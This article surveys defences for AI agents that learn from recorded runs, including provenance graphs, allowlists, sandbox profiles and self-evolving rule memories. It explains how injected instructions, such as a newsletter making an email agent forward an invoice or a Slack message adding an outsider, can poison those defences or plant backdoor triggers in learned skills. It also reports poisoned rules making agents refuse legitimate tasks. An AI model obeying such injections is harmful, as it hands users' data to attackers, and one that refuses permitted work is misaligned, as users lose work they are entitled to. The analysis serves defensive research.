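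Reviewers who see almost nothing but harmless entries may also stop paying attention. According to a blog post by the software company OpenReplay, users approve about 93% of the permission prompts from Claude Code, a coding agent. Most of those prompts presumably deserve approval, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. In the shop's recording, the harmless share is even higher, at 199 of 200 runs.

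### Recording where each value came from

In all 29 legitimate forwards, the recipient came from the owner's request, but in the hijacked run it came from the newsletter. Agent-Sentry learns from the origin of each value, called its provenance. For each argument of each tool call, the agent must report which earlier step supplied the value and whether the agent copied, derived or invented it. The operator sorts the tools that fetch data into trusted ones, such as the user's own contact list, and untrusted ones, such as incoming email. A run then becomes a graph of how values flowed from one step to the next.

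The reports come from the same model that an injection may have hijacked, so the software checks them against the text where it can. For example, if the agent attributes an address to the user's request but the address appears word for word in an email, the software treats this as a warning sign.

When the agent is about to take an action with outside effects, such as sending money or an email, up to three checks follow:

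1. A structural check looks only at the graph, never at the wording of what the agent read, and labels the action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. Sequeira and Iqbal built a machine-learned version, which uses 17 measurements of the graph, and a rule-based version, which combines 11 hand-written tests.
2. Ambiguous actions go to an allowlist, which contains argument values from earlier benign runs. Each entry names a tool, an argument and a value, for instance the forwarding tool, its recipient field and the bookkeeper's address. The list covers recipients, account numbers, file references and similar items, but not free text such as the body of an email.
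3. If the allowlist doesn't settle the matter, a separate language model reads the user's request and short excerpts of the untrusted content, and decides whether the action serves the request.

With the machine-learned version, the language model had to decide only about 3% of the actions. With the rule-based version it decided 31%.

Sequeira and Iqbal tested the system on recorded runs of seven simulated agents, including ones for banking, travel and shopping. They had a language model generate 757 more tasks, along with 3,734 rephrased versions of them, because existing benchmarks contained few. The table gives the share of legitimate runs that the system allowed, followed by the share of successful attacks that it blocked.

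| Learned from | Tested on | Machine-learned version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| generated tasks | other generated tasks | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| generated tasks | benchmark tasks | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| benchmark tasks | other benchmark tasks | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| benchmark tasks | the same benchmark tasks | – | 95.1% / 94.3% |

The abstract reports the figures in the last row, which come from a system that had already learned from every trace in the test. The rows above it are a better guide to new requests. (For the third row, the machine-learned version also had a tenth of the generated runs to learn from, because the benchmark tasks supplied only 126 benign traces.)

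The second row is the closest case here to learning on a clean machine. An operator can keep staged runs clean by writing all the emails, files and web pages that the agent will read. The generated tasks were clean because the researchers controlled their content in the same way. When the system moved from those tasks to the benchmark's, the machine-learned version stopped more than a third of the legitimate runs. One reason is that the benchmark's requests tend to leave important details to a file, as in "read this file and pay the bill", whereas the generated ones usually name at least one detail, such as the account number. A shop owner who staged runs with invented emails and her own idea of a typical request would probably have the same problem.

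### Who decides that a run was benign?

Sequeira and Iqbal count a run as benign only if nothing the agent had access to contained an injection. They can apply this definition because they planted every injection themselves. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a benchmark with 128 attack scenarios, creates its benign comparison runs similarly, by replacing the injection with ordinary content in 16 of those scenarios. The shop's owner can't replace an injection she doesn't know about. She would have to examine every message in her inbox to label a run benign by Sequeira and Iqbal's definition.

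An operator might instead label a run benign if the user got what they asked for. This would mislabel the run in the email example, because the agent delivered the summary as well as the invoice. Sequeira and Iqbal also expect operators to update the system periodically after deployment with newly observed traces, and each update needs new labels.

We can infer from their published rules what one wrong label could do, though they didn't test mislabelled traces. Suppose the hijacked run enters the benign traces, so the allowlist gains an entry for the forwarding tool, the recipient field and the attacker's address. Weeks later, another email tells the agent to forward a contract to the same address. The structural check will probably label this action ambiguous, because the recipient comes from an untrusted message.

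The paper is inconsistent about what the allowlist does next. Under its formula, the allowlist refers an action to the language model if at least one value is both missing from the list and unverifiable, meaning that its source is unknown, untrusted or doesn't contain it. It also refers actions that have no arguments of the kinds it covers. The attacker's address is on the list, so the allowlist passes the action wherever the address came from, and the language model never examines it. The entry covers only the address, so the agent could forward any document to it.

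According to the paper's prose, a value must be on the list and also come from a trusted source. The address came from an email, so the action would go to the language model, which would have a good chance of detecting that nobody had requested the action. This version of the rule is much safer, but it depends on the trusted sources staying clean. If the agent had added the attacker to the owner's contact list during the hijacked run, the address would later come from a trusted source.

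A wrong label can also weaken the structural check. The rule-based version blocks an action if it shows a combination of warnings that occurred in several malicious actions and in no benign one. A single hostile action mislabeled as benign therefore prevents the software from using that action's combination of warnings as a reason to block. Several of the 11 tests also compare an action with benign traces, for example by checking whether one tool ever followed another. If the hijacked run is among those traces, its own sequence would count as previously seen. The machine-learned version should tolerate one wrong label better, because it learns from thousands of actions at once.

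Other designs depend on the same label. *ActGov* (2026) uses benign traces to find rules that are too strict, so a hijacked run among them would count as evidence for relaxing the rule that should have stopped it. An administrator does review each proposed rule before it takes effect. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) instead learns from runs that a language model has judged harmful. The next section covers what an attacker can do with such a defence.

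### The chance of a contaminated run

Let q be the share of runs in which the agent reads an injection, and s the chance that it then does what the injection demands. A run is contaminated with probability qs, so if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of R runs is contaminated is

C = 1 − (1 − qs)^R

This is the formula for merged machines from the third section, with qs in place of the chance for one machine. An injection counts towards q only when it reaches the model. For an exposure, *Compromise Is Not Consequence* requires the call that fetches the content to be valid, within the agent's permitted scope and successful, so a hostile email that nobody asks the agent to open is not an exposure.

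If the agent reads an injection in 1% of runs and 2% of those injections succeed, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 5,000 runs is hijacked. The table shows the chance under other assumptions.

| Runs recorded | q = 1%, s = 2% | q = 1%, s = 5% | q = 10%, s = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 11% |
| 200 | 3.9% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |

With the first set of assumptions, the chance stays below 5% for up to about 250 runs. But short recordings lead to poor policies. When Abaev and colleagues learned patterns from 10 runs, the patterns were so general that they accepted practically any input. Those learned from 60 runs were much tighter. An agent with many users and many kinds of task would presumably need far more than 60.

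All of these values for q and s are assumptions. Sequeira and Iqbal give one measured indication of s. Benchmark injections succeeded less than 5% of the time against Qwen 3.5-35B when it ran the office and GitHub agents. That is a mid-sized model that the researchers could run on their own hardware, so the figure doesn't carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. The success rate was so low that they added a second, more easily hijacked model to collect enough successful attacks.

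The success rate also depends on how the attacker words the injection. Sequeira and Iqbal repeated their benchmark attacks with different wordings. They collected 532 successful attacks with an elaborate wording that presents itself as important instructions, and 78 with a plain "TODO" followed by the attacker's goal. If they tried both equally often, the elaborate wording's success rate was almost seven times as high. Real attackers can also keep trying new wordings until one works, which a fixed benchmark doesn't capture.

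Better models would lower s, but s would have to be very small to make long recordings safe. If 1% of runs are exposed, keeping the chance of contamination below 5% over 5,000 runs would require injections to succeed no more than about once in a thousand attempts.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which fails when many runs read the same newsletter. Suppose 1% of 5,000 runs, or 50 runs, read the same injected newsletter, and its wording either always works on the agent or never does, with a 2% chance that it works. The chance of contamination is then only 2%, instead of 63%. But if contamination happens, all 50 runs contain the same hostile action, and any minimum count low enough to keep ordinary recipients would let it through. A minimum count handles independent injections more easily, because they would produce one hijacked run on average, and if there were two, they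 would probably name different addresses.

### Sandboxes that write a profile from a run

Some tools learn from an agent without looking at its tool calls. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses, and several sandboxes for AI agents can generate their rules, called a profile, from a recorded run.

One of them, nono, has a command that runs a program, records the files and network connections it uses, and offers to save the result as a profile. The command first warns the user that the program will run without a sandbox and with full access to the system. The warning doesn't mention what an agent might read during the run. If a coding agent follows instructions injected into a web page while the tool is recording, no sandbox limits the damage, and the files the agent opens for the attacker also go into the proposed profile.

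nono's developers have since deprecated this command. They recommend an ordinary sandboxed run, which reports whatever the sandbox refused and offers to add it to the profile. This is considerably safer, because the hostile action fails the first time and the user has to approve it before it can succeed. The user still has to recognise it. A request to read the private key for remote logins may look suspicious, but a coding agent also needs that key to upload code. nono can reduce this problem by running individual tools in sandboxes of their own, so that a program such as git has access to credentials that the agent itself doesn't have.

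Greywall has a learning mode that traces a command's file access and generates a configuration template, and its manual demonstrates this on the coding agent opencode. According to wshoffner.dev's *The Blackwall Between Your AI Agent and Your Filesystem*, this mode captures every file the agent touches. A proposal for Sandlock, another sandbox, would record one run and produce a profile, described there as "definitely works, definitely minimal". Such a profile is minimal only in that it allows little beyond what happened in the run, so if an injection caused some of that activity, the profile allows it too.

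Learning from a single run keeps the chance of contamination low, at 0.02% when q is 1% and s is 2%. But a single run misses most of what an agent will need later, and the Sandlock proposal includes an option to merge new runs into an existing profile. After 5,000 merged runs, the chance rises to 63%.

Approval can also become a formality. A feature request for OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, proposes a permissive run that drafts network rules, each with a confidence score, and then one command that approves them all. In its example, a connection to GitHub through ssh scores 88%. The developer wants to find everything an agent needs in one run instead of after three failed ones. Bulk approval serves that aim well, but it also removes the step at which somebody might ask why the agent contacted a particular address.

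The *profile audit* in grith, a program that supervises agents, suggests changes to a profile but leaves the user to make them. grith's manual explains that a change to a profile is a change of policy and should be deliberate. It advises users to treat calls as routine if they are frequent and look legitimate. But an injection that appears in many runs would produce frequent calls, and a call that forwards an invoice looks legitimate. grith also has a feature that learns which kinds of call the user trusts and interrupts less over time.

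A sandbox profile of the shop's email agent would not be contaminated, but it would be of little use. The agent sends all its mail through one provider, so the sandbox records the same connection whether the invoice goes to the bookkeeper or to the attacker. Rules about files and network addresses are too coarse to capture the attacker's email address or to block mail sent to it.

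## What happens when an agent's defences learn from attacked runs?

The effect of learning from attacked runs depends on whether a defence learns permissions or prohibitions. AgentGuardian and Agent-Sentry's allowlist learn permissions, so a hijacked run among their supposedly benign traces makes the policy too loose. Other defences allow everything at first and add a prohibition whenever they detect an attack. If the prohibition is broader than the attack, the agent starts refusing legitimate requests.

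In the example of the shop owner's email agent, a newsletter made the agent forward an invoice to an outside address in one of 200 runs. A tool that learns prohibitions, and has recognised the attack, needs a rule against what happened, but many rules fit a single run:

| Possible rule | Legitimate forwards refused, out of 29 | Stops the same trick with a new address? |
|---|---|---|
| never forward anything to this address | 0 | no |
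| forward only to people the owner's request names | 0 | yes |
| never forward messages | 29 | yes |

Nothing in the hijacked run favours the second rule over the third. The 29 legitimate forwards would show that the third rule is wrong, but a defence that learns only from attacks does not use them.

Labelling mistakes also have different effects. If a tool that learns prohibitions misses an attack, it writes no rule, and the agent is as exposed as before. If it labels a benign run as an attack, it may block something the user needs, though the user will at least notice the refusals.

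### How Self-Evolving Defense turns attacks into rules

*Self-Evolving Defense* describes a system of this kind, SED for short, which leaves the agent's model unchanged and adds written rules to its instructions. It works in four steps:

1. After each run, a language model acting as judge reads the whole trace and decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, it also records the type of failure and the evidence for it.
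2. A rule writer, also a language model, turns the harmful run into at most three rules. Each rule specifies when it applies, which signs the agent should look for and how it should respond.
3. An organiser compares each new rule with those in memory. It may merge the rule with a similar one, group several under a more general rule, or add it separately.
4. Before the next run, SED picks up to three rules whose text is most similar to the user's request and adds them to the agent's instructions, along with the general rules above them.

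A kernel enforces its policy whatever the program does. SED's rules are mostly text that the agent reads, so they work only if the agent's model applies them correctly. (In one of the benchmarks, a separate check can also block a tool call before it runs.)

SED stores nothing from runs that the judge considers benign or in which the agent refused. The rule writer therefore never receives the refusals caused by an overly broad rule, and has no evidence that the rule is too broad. SED can rewrite a rule whose success rate falls below 40%, but if success means only that no harm occurred, a rule that refused everything would have a 100% success rate.

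One test of SED used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated services such as banking and workplace chat and encounter injected instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model, SED reduced the share of injections that succeeded from 49.0% to 0.42%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 89.7% of its tasks with or without SED.

In another test, SED became somewhat too strict. On a benchmark of harmful and harmless multi-step tasks, it wrote 14 rules from 11 harmful runs. When the researchers froze these rules and applied them to the harmless tasks, refusals rose from 0% to 5.1%, and the average score fell from 66.9% to 64.7%. When SED kept learning during the harmless tasks, the score fell to 63.1%. Some of those tasks included steps that look harmful on their own, such as paying an investigator through a hidden website. The judge labelled these runs harmful,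 and the resulting rules blocked similar harmless ones.

### Poisoning SED with one injection

The losses in those tests were small, and nobody was trying to cause them. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tests whether an attacker could cause larger ones on purpose, using AgentDojo's simulated version of Slack, the workplace chat service. The attacker hides an instruction in content the agent reads, telling it to add an outside user to a private channel. The agent obeys, and the judge correctly labels the run harmful. The rule writer should then forbid membership changes that come from untrusted content, but it may instead write a rule that treats membership changes in general as unsafe.

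The error arises only when the rule writer generalises; the attacker never touches SED's memory, and the judge makes no mistake. An overly general rule gives an attacker more access if it allows actions and takes access away from the user if it prohibits them.

Noor and Jiang ran the experiment ten times, using Nemotron, a 30-billion-parameter model, as the agent and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to do the judging and write the rules. For comparison, they gave SED a clean memory containing what it had learned from one ordinary injection unrelated to membership. Each repetition tested five legitimate requests to add or invite people and four unrelated chat tasks. SED learned nothing further during the tests.

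| | Clean memory | After one poisoned run |
|---|---|---|
| legitimate membership and invitation tasks completed | 50 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| repetitions that fell short on these tasks | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| unrelated tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

The defence still worked against the original injection, which failed in all 60 attempts with the poisoned memory. An agent without any memory obeyed the injection in all six attempts of a single reference run. An operator who tested only whether SED still stopped attacks would find nothing wrong.

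One poisoned run was enough to create the rule, and further ones didn't broaden it. The rule was still in memory after a period of benign use. By then the agent completed about 60–65% of the legitimate tasks, but it still had trouble when a user asked it to add several people at once.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The agent completed 36% of the tasks in the first batch of ten repetitions, 52% in a second batch of ten, and 27% in a pilot with three. Noor and Jiang give statistical ranges of 24–50% and 38–65% for the two larger batches, but these are probably too narrow, because the five tasks in a repetition depend on the same learned rules and so aren't independent. The finding that all ten repetitions fell short is more reliable, though that result could still occur if only about 70% of repetitions fell short in the long run.

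According to *Self-Evolving Defense*, SED's judge never sees the benchmark's labels. But Noor and Jiang also report that the released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's own security checker to decide which runs to store. No such checker exists outside a benchmark, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge instead. If the released code produced the 0.42% figure, SED had more reliable labels in that test than an operator could provide.

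### Models that resist the injection

SED can learn a bad rule from this attack only if the agent first obeys the injection. Noor and Jiang therefore tested how often several undefended models obeyed it.

| Model | Chat: add a user | Banking: add a payee |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | no figure | 0 of 16 |

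The last three models resisted every injection, so SED had nothing to learn from them. (The paper reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also resisted in the chat setting, but its table has only the banking result.) The poisoning worked on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but less consistently, because the rule writer sometimes wrote a suitably narrow rule.

Kimi K3 resisted Noor and Jiang's particular injections, but that doesn't show that newer models are safe from the attack. In the tests reported in *Self-Evolving Defense*, an undefended Kimi K3 carried out 41% of the indirect injections aimed at a customer records agent, 26% of those aimed at an office workflow agent and 37% of those aimed at a coding agent.

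An attacker can also keep trying, and a single success was enough to poison SED's memory in the experiment.

### Bad rules without an attacker

A judge that mistakes a legitimate run for an attack can poison the memory by itself. Noor and Jiang saw SED's judge make this mistake on runs where an agent added an internal colleague, summarised a restricted channel for someone with access to it, or made a legitimate change to a data field. Judging security-sensitive work correctly often requires knowing who has authority to request it, which the trace may not show.

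They didn't measure how often such mistakes happen, but even a low rate could matter because most runs are benign. In the previous section's example, injections hijacked 0.02% of runs, or about one in 5,000. If the judge wrongly labels 0.1% of benign runs as harmful, those 5,000 runs would also produce about five false alarms, and SED would learn from about five harmless runs for every real attack.

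Requiring several harmful runs before writing a rule would filter out some of these mistakes, but an attacker could then repeat a successful injection until SED reached the minimum. This is a considerable drawback for a defence meant to learn from its first failure.

### Attacks on the learner that failed

Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct ways to corrupt SED, and none worked. They tried to get the attacker's instructions copied into a stored rule, but the rule writer turned them into a defensive rule instead. Adding many other memories didn't hide a useful rule, because SED retrieves rules by their relevance to the request. Related rules designed to make the organiser produce an unsafe general rule either left the protection unchanged or strengthened it.

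The other two attacks targeted the judge. In ten cases, tool results contained forged evidence that a harmful action had succeeded, such as a fake audit log. This evidence didn't mislead the judge in any of the ten. The judge also detected the harm in all three cases where the attacker had split it into steps that each looked innocent.

These tests are small. Even if forged evidence fooled the judge a quarter of the time, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten attempts failed. The evidence on split attacks is weaker still, with only three cases. But the failures suggest that this system's weak point is how the rule writer generalises from real attacks.

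### Two ways to narrow the rules

Noor and Jiang tested two repairs. One gives the rule writer a matched example, a benign run that resembles the attack, to show what must remain allowed. In the email example, this would be a run in which the owner asks the agent to forward an invoice to her bookkeeper. Somebody has to supply a suitable example.

The other repair checks each proposed rule before SED saves it. A language model invents eight legitimate requests of the same kind as the attack, with new names and channels. One test checks whether the rule forbids actions such as adding or inviting people regardless of who asked for them. A second test uses a language model to judge whether the rule would block the invented requests. If either test finds the rule too broad, the rule writer tries to narrow it, at most twice, and each new version must still detect the original attack. If no version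 passes, SED keeps the narrowest one that detects the attack.

| Legitimate tasks completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| with a matched example | 82% | 72% |
| with the broadness check | 88% | 60% |

Neither repair weakened protection against the injection, which failed in all 60 attempts in every condition. The two repairs did about equally well on Nemotron (41 versus 44 tasks out of 50), and the one that did worse there did better on gpt-oss-120b.

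The gpt-oss-120b figures are hard to interpret. Noor and Jiang say they counted only the two tasks the model could reliably do, which makes 20 attempts over ten repetitions. But 44% and 72% of 20 aren't whole numbers, so either the number of attempts or the choice of tasks must have been different from what they describe.

On Nemotron, when a user asked the agent to add several people at once, the broadness check succeeded in eight of ten repetitions and the matched example in three of ten. Eight invented requests cover more of the legitimate versions of an action than a single benign example can. Of the 25 rules SED proposed during this test, 15 were already narrow enough, the check narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad.

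Both repairs left some refusals. In some cases, the rule correctly allowed the user's request, but the agent still refused because the request closely resembled the attack. Better rules can't fully prevent this as long as a language model has to apply them.

The broadness check may also be less effective in other settings. Noor and Jiang designed it around adding, inviting and granting access, the same kinds of action that their evaluation measured, so an agent that pays bills or deletes files would need an adapted version. Noor and Jiang tested only SED, with one model as both judge and rule writer, and mostly one kind of request in one simulated workplace.

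### Poisoning a memory that contains both sides

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea of a matched example in *Membrane*. Their guard decides whether a request may reach the model, and each entry in its memory describes when to block a kind of request and which similar requests to allow. They tested both kinds of error in this memory by labelling safe requests as unsafe to cause refusals, or unsafe requests as safe to let attacks through.

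They also compared two attackers, one who could influence only the feedback the guard learns from and one who could write entries directly into memory. The tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, along with harmless counterparts that Choi and colleagues created. The guard first learned from 80 harmful and 80 harmless requests.

| Attacker | Poison rate | Harmless requests refused (safe labelled as unsafe) | Attacks that succeeded (unsafe labelled as safe) |
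|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| influences feedback | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| influences feedback | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| writes to memory | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% |
| writes to memory | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% |

Poisoning made the guard refuse up to three times as many harmless requests, but the guard let through hardly any more attacks. The percentages all fit a test of 240 requests, in which case the rise in attacks let through, from 2.1% to 2.5%, is a single request. Even the poison designed to let attacks through raised refusals in one case, from 5.0% to 9.2% at the 20% poisoning rate, when the attacker influenced only the feedback.

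Choi and colleagues explain that the guard treats retrieved entries as background information that doesn't override its own judgement. A false entry calling a dangerous request safe therefore competes with the underlying model's existing ability to recognise danger. The guard also filters out irrelevant entries, and poisoned entries were rarely retrieved in the first place.

An allow list has no such second check, so Membrane's resistance to poison that loosens the guard is weak evidence that a learned policy whose rules alone decide the outcome would resist it too.

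Choi and colleagues also tested a safeguard based on provenance. When they gave unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight, the directly written poison never came up, and both measures stayed close to their clean levels. But a guard in daily use would learn mostly from unvetted experience, and low weights would presumably also reduce how much it learns from that experience. The researchers didn't test an attacker who also knows the guard's instructions and designs entries to exploit the "allow" part, and this poisoning test didn't involve agents that use tools.

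### Skills and memories learned from successful runs

Some agents learn from past runs to get better at their work. Many save what they learn as skills, files of instructions that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. A poisoned run can add unwanted behaviour to these skills, so the resulting error is more like an allow policy's than SED's.

*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) describes tests in which the attacker could only submit requests, like any other user. The attacker aimed to produce a skill that worked normally but added an extra action whenever a particular trigger appeared in the task. The extra actions were harmless stand-ins, such as appending a record to an answer.

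When five of the 40 runs the system learned from were poisoned, the skill later both completed the task and performed the extra action in 39.4% of triggered tests. With 20 poisoned runs, this rose to 51.7%. Five more updates from benign runs didn't remove the behaviour, and accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed broadly stable. In a separate comparison, skills learned only from benign runs never showed the behaviour.

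A minimum count of two or three runs, as in the earlier examples, wouldn't have excluded poison that appeared in five runs. The attack's success rate also depended on the model. It was about 70% with GPT-5.5 in both skill systems tested, higher than with the weaker Qwen model. Specialised safety versions of two open-weight models lowered the rate for one and raised it for the other.

Poisoned runs don't have to contain anything false or harmful. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents correct solutions to unusual problems, along with warnings that ignoring the method could be disastrous. The agents turned these cases into general rules and applied them where they didn't work. With GPT-4o, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 91.4% to 40.3%, and on medical questions from 87.1% to 42.9%. Across maths, medicine and tool use, the attack succeeded in 52% to 72% of cases.

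The effect was small when untypical cases made up a small share of the batch the agent learned from, and largest when they made up all of it. Benign cases apparently showed the agent that the method didn't always apply. This fits Noor and Jiang's results, since SED writes rules only from harmful runs, and adding one benign example helped.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model screen the material for false or harmful content. This screening cut the success rates of four other attacks on agents to below 15%, but the success rate of their own attack fell only from 59% to 40%, because each case was correct in its own context.

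*SkillPoison* (2026) gives a smaller example from data analysis. In several successful runs, the agent renumbered the rows of a table and discarded the old row labels, which was fine for those tasks. The records attributed the success to this step, so it became part of a lasting skill. In a later task, the agent followed the skill and failed, but it succeeded without the attack. This illustrative case doesn't show how often such failures happen.

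The earlier question of who decides that a run was benign is harder to answer here, because an operator could check all of these data analysis runs, find that the agent did what the user asked, and still end up with a harmful skill.

### Has anyone tested a contaminated allow policy?

A direct test would replace a known number of benign runs with hijacked ones, learn an allow policy from the mixture, and count how many later attacks the policy permits. Repeating the test with a policy learned only from benign runs would show how many of those attacks were permitted because of the contamination. None of the agent studies described here ran this test or otherwise measured the effect on allow policies, though other researchers may have.

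AgentGuardian's staging data contained no attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal could have tested how Agent-Sentry behaves after learning from attacked runs by moving a few of their successful attack runs into the benign set and rebuilding the system. Noor and Jiang measured refusals caused by prohibitions, which doesn't show how many attacks a loosened allow list would let through.

Such a test should include variations on the original attack as well as exact repeats. Suppose the email agent's policy has learned from the run in which an attacker used the newsletter to steal an invoice. If the policy lists recipients one by one, it will permit a second theft to the same address but block one to a new address. If the learner has merged the attacker's address and the tax adviser's into a pattern for any outside address, the policy will permit both. A test that used only the original address would give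 the two policies the same score, even though the second permits theft by any attacker who can get the agent to read an email.
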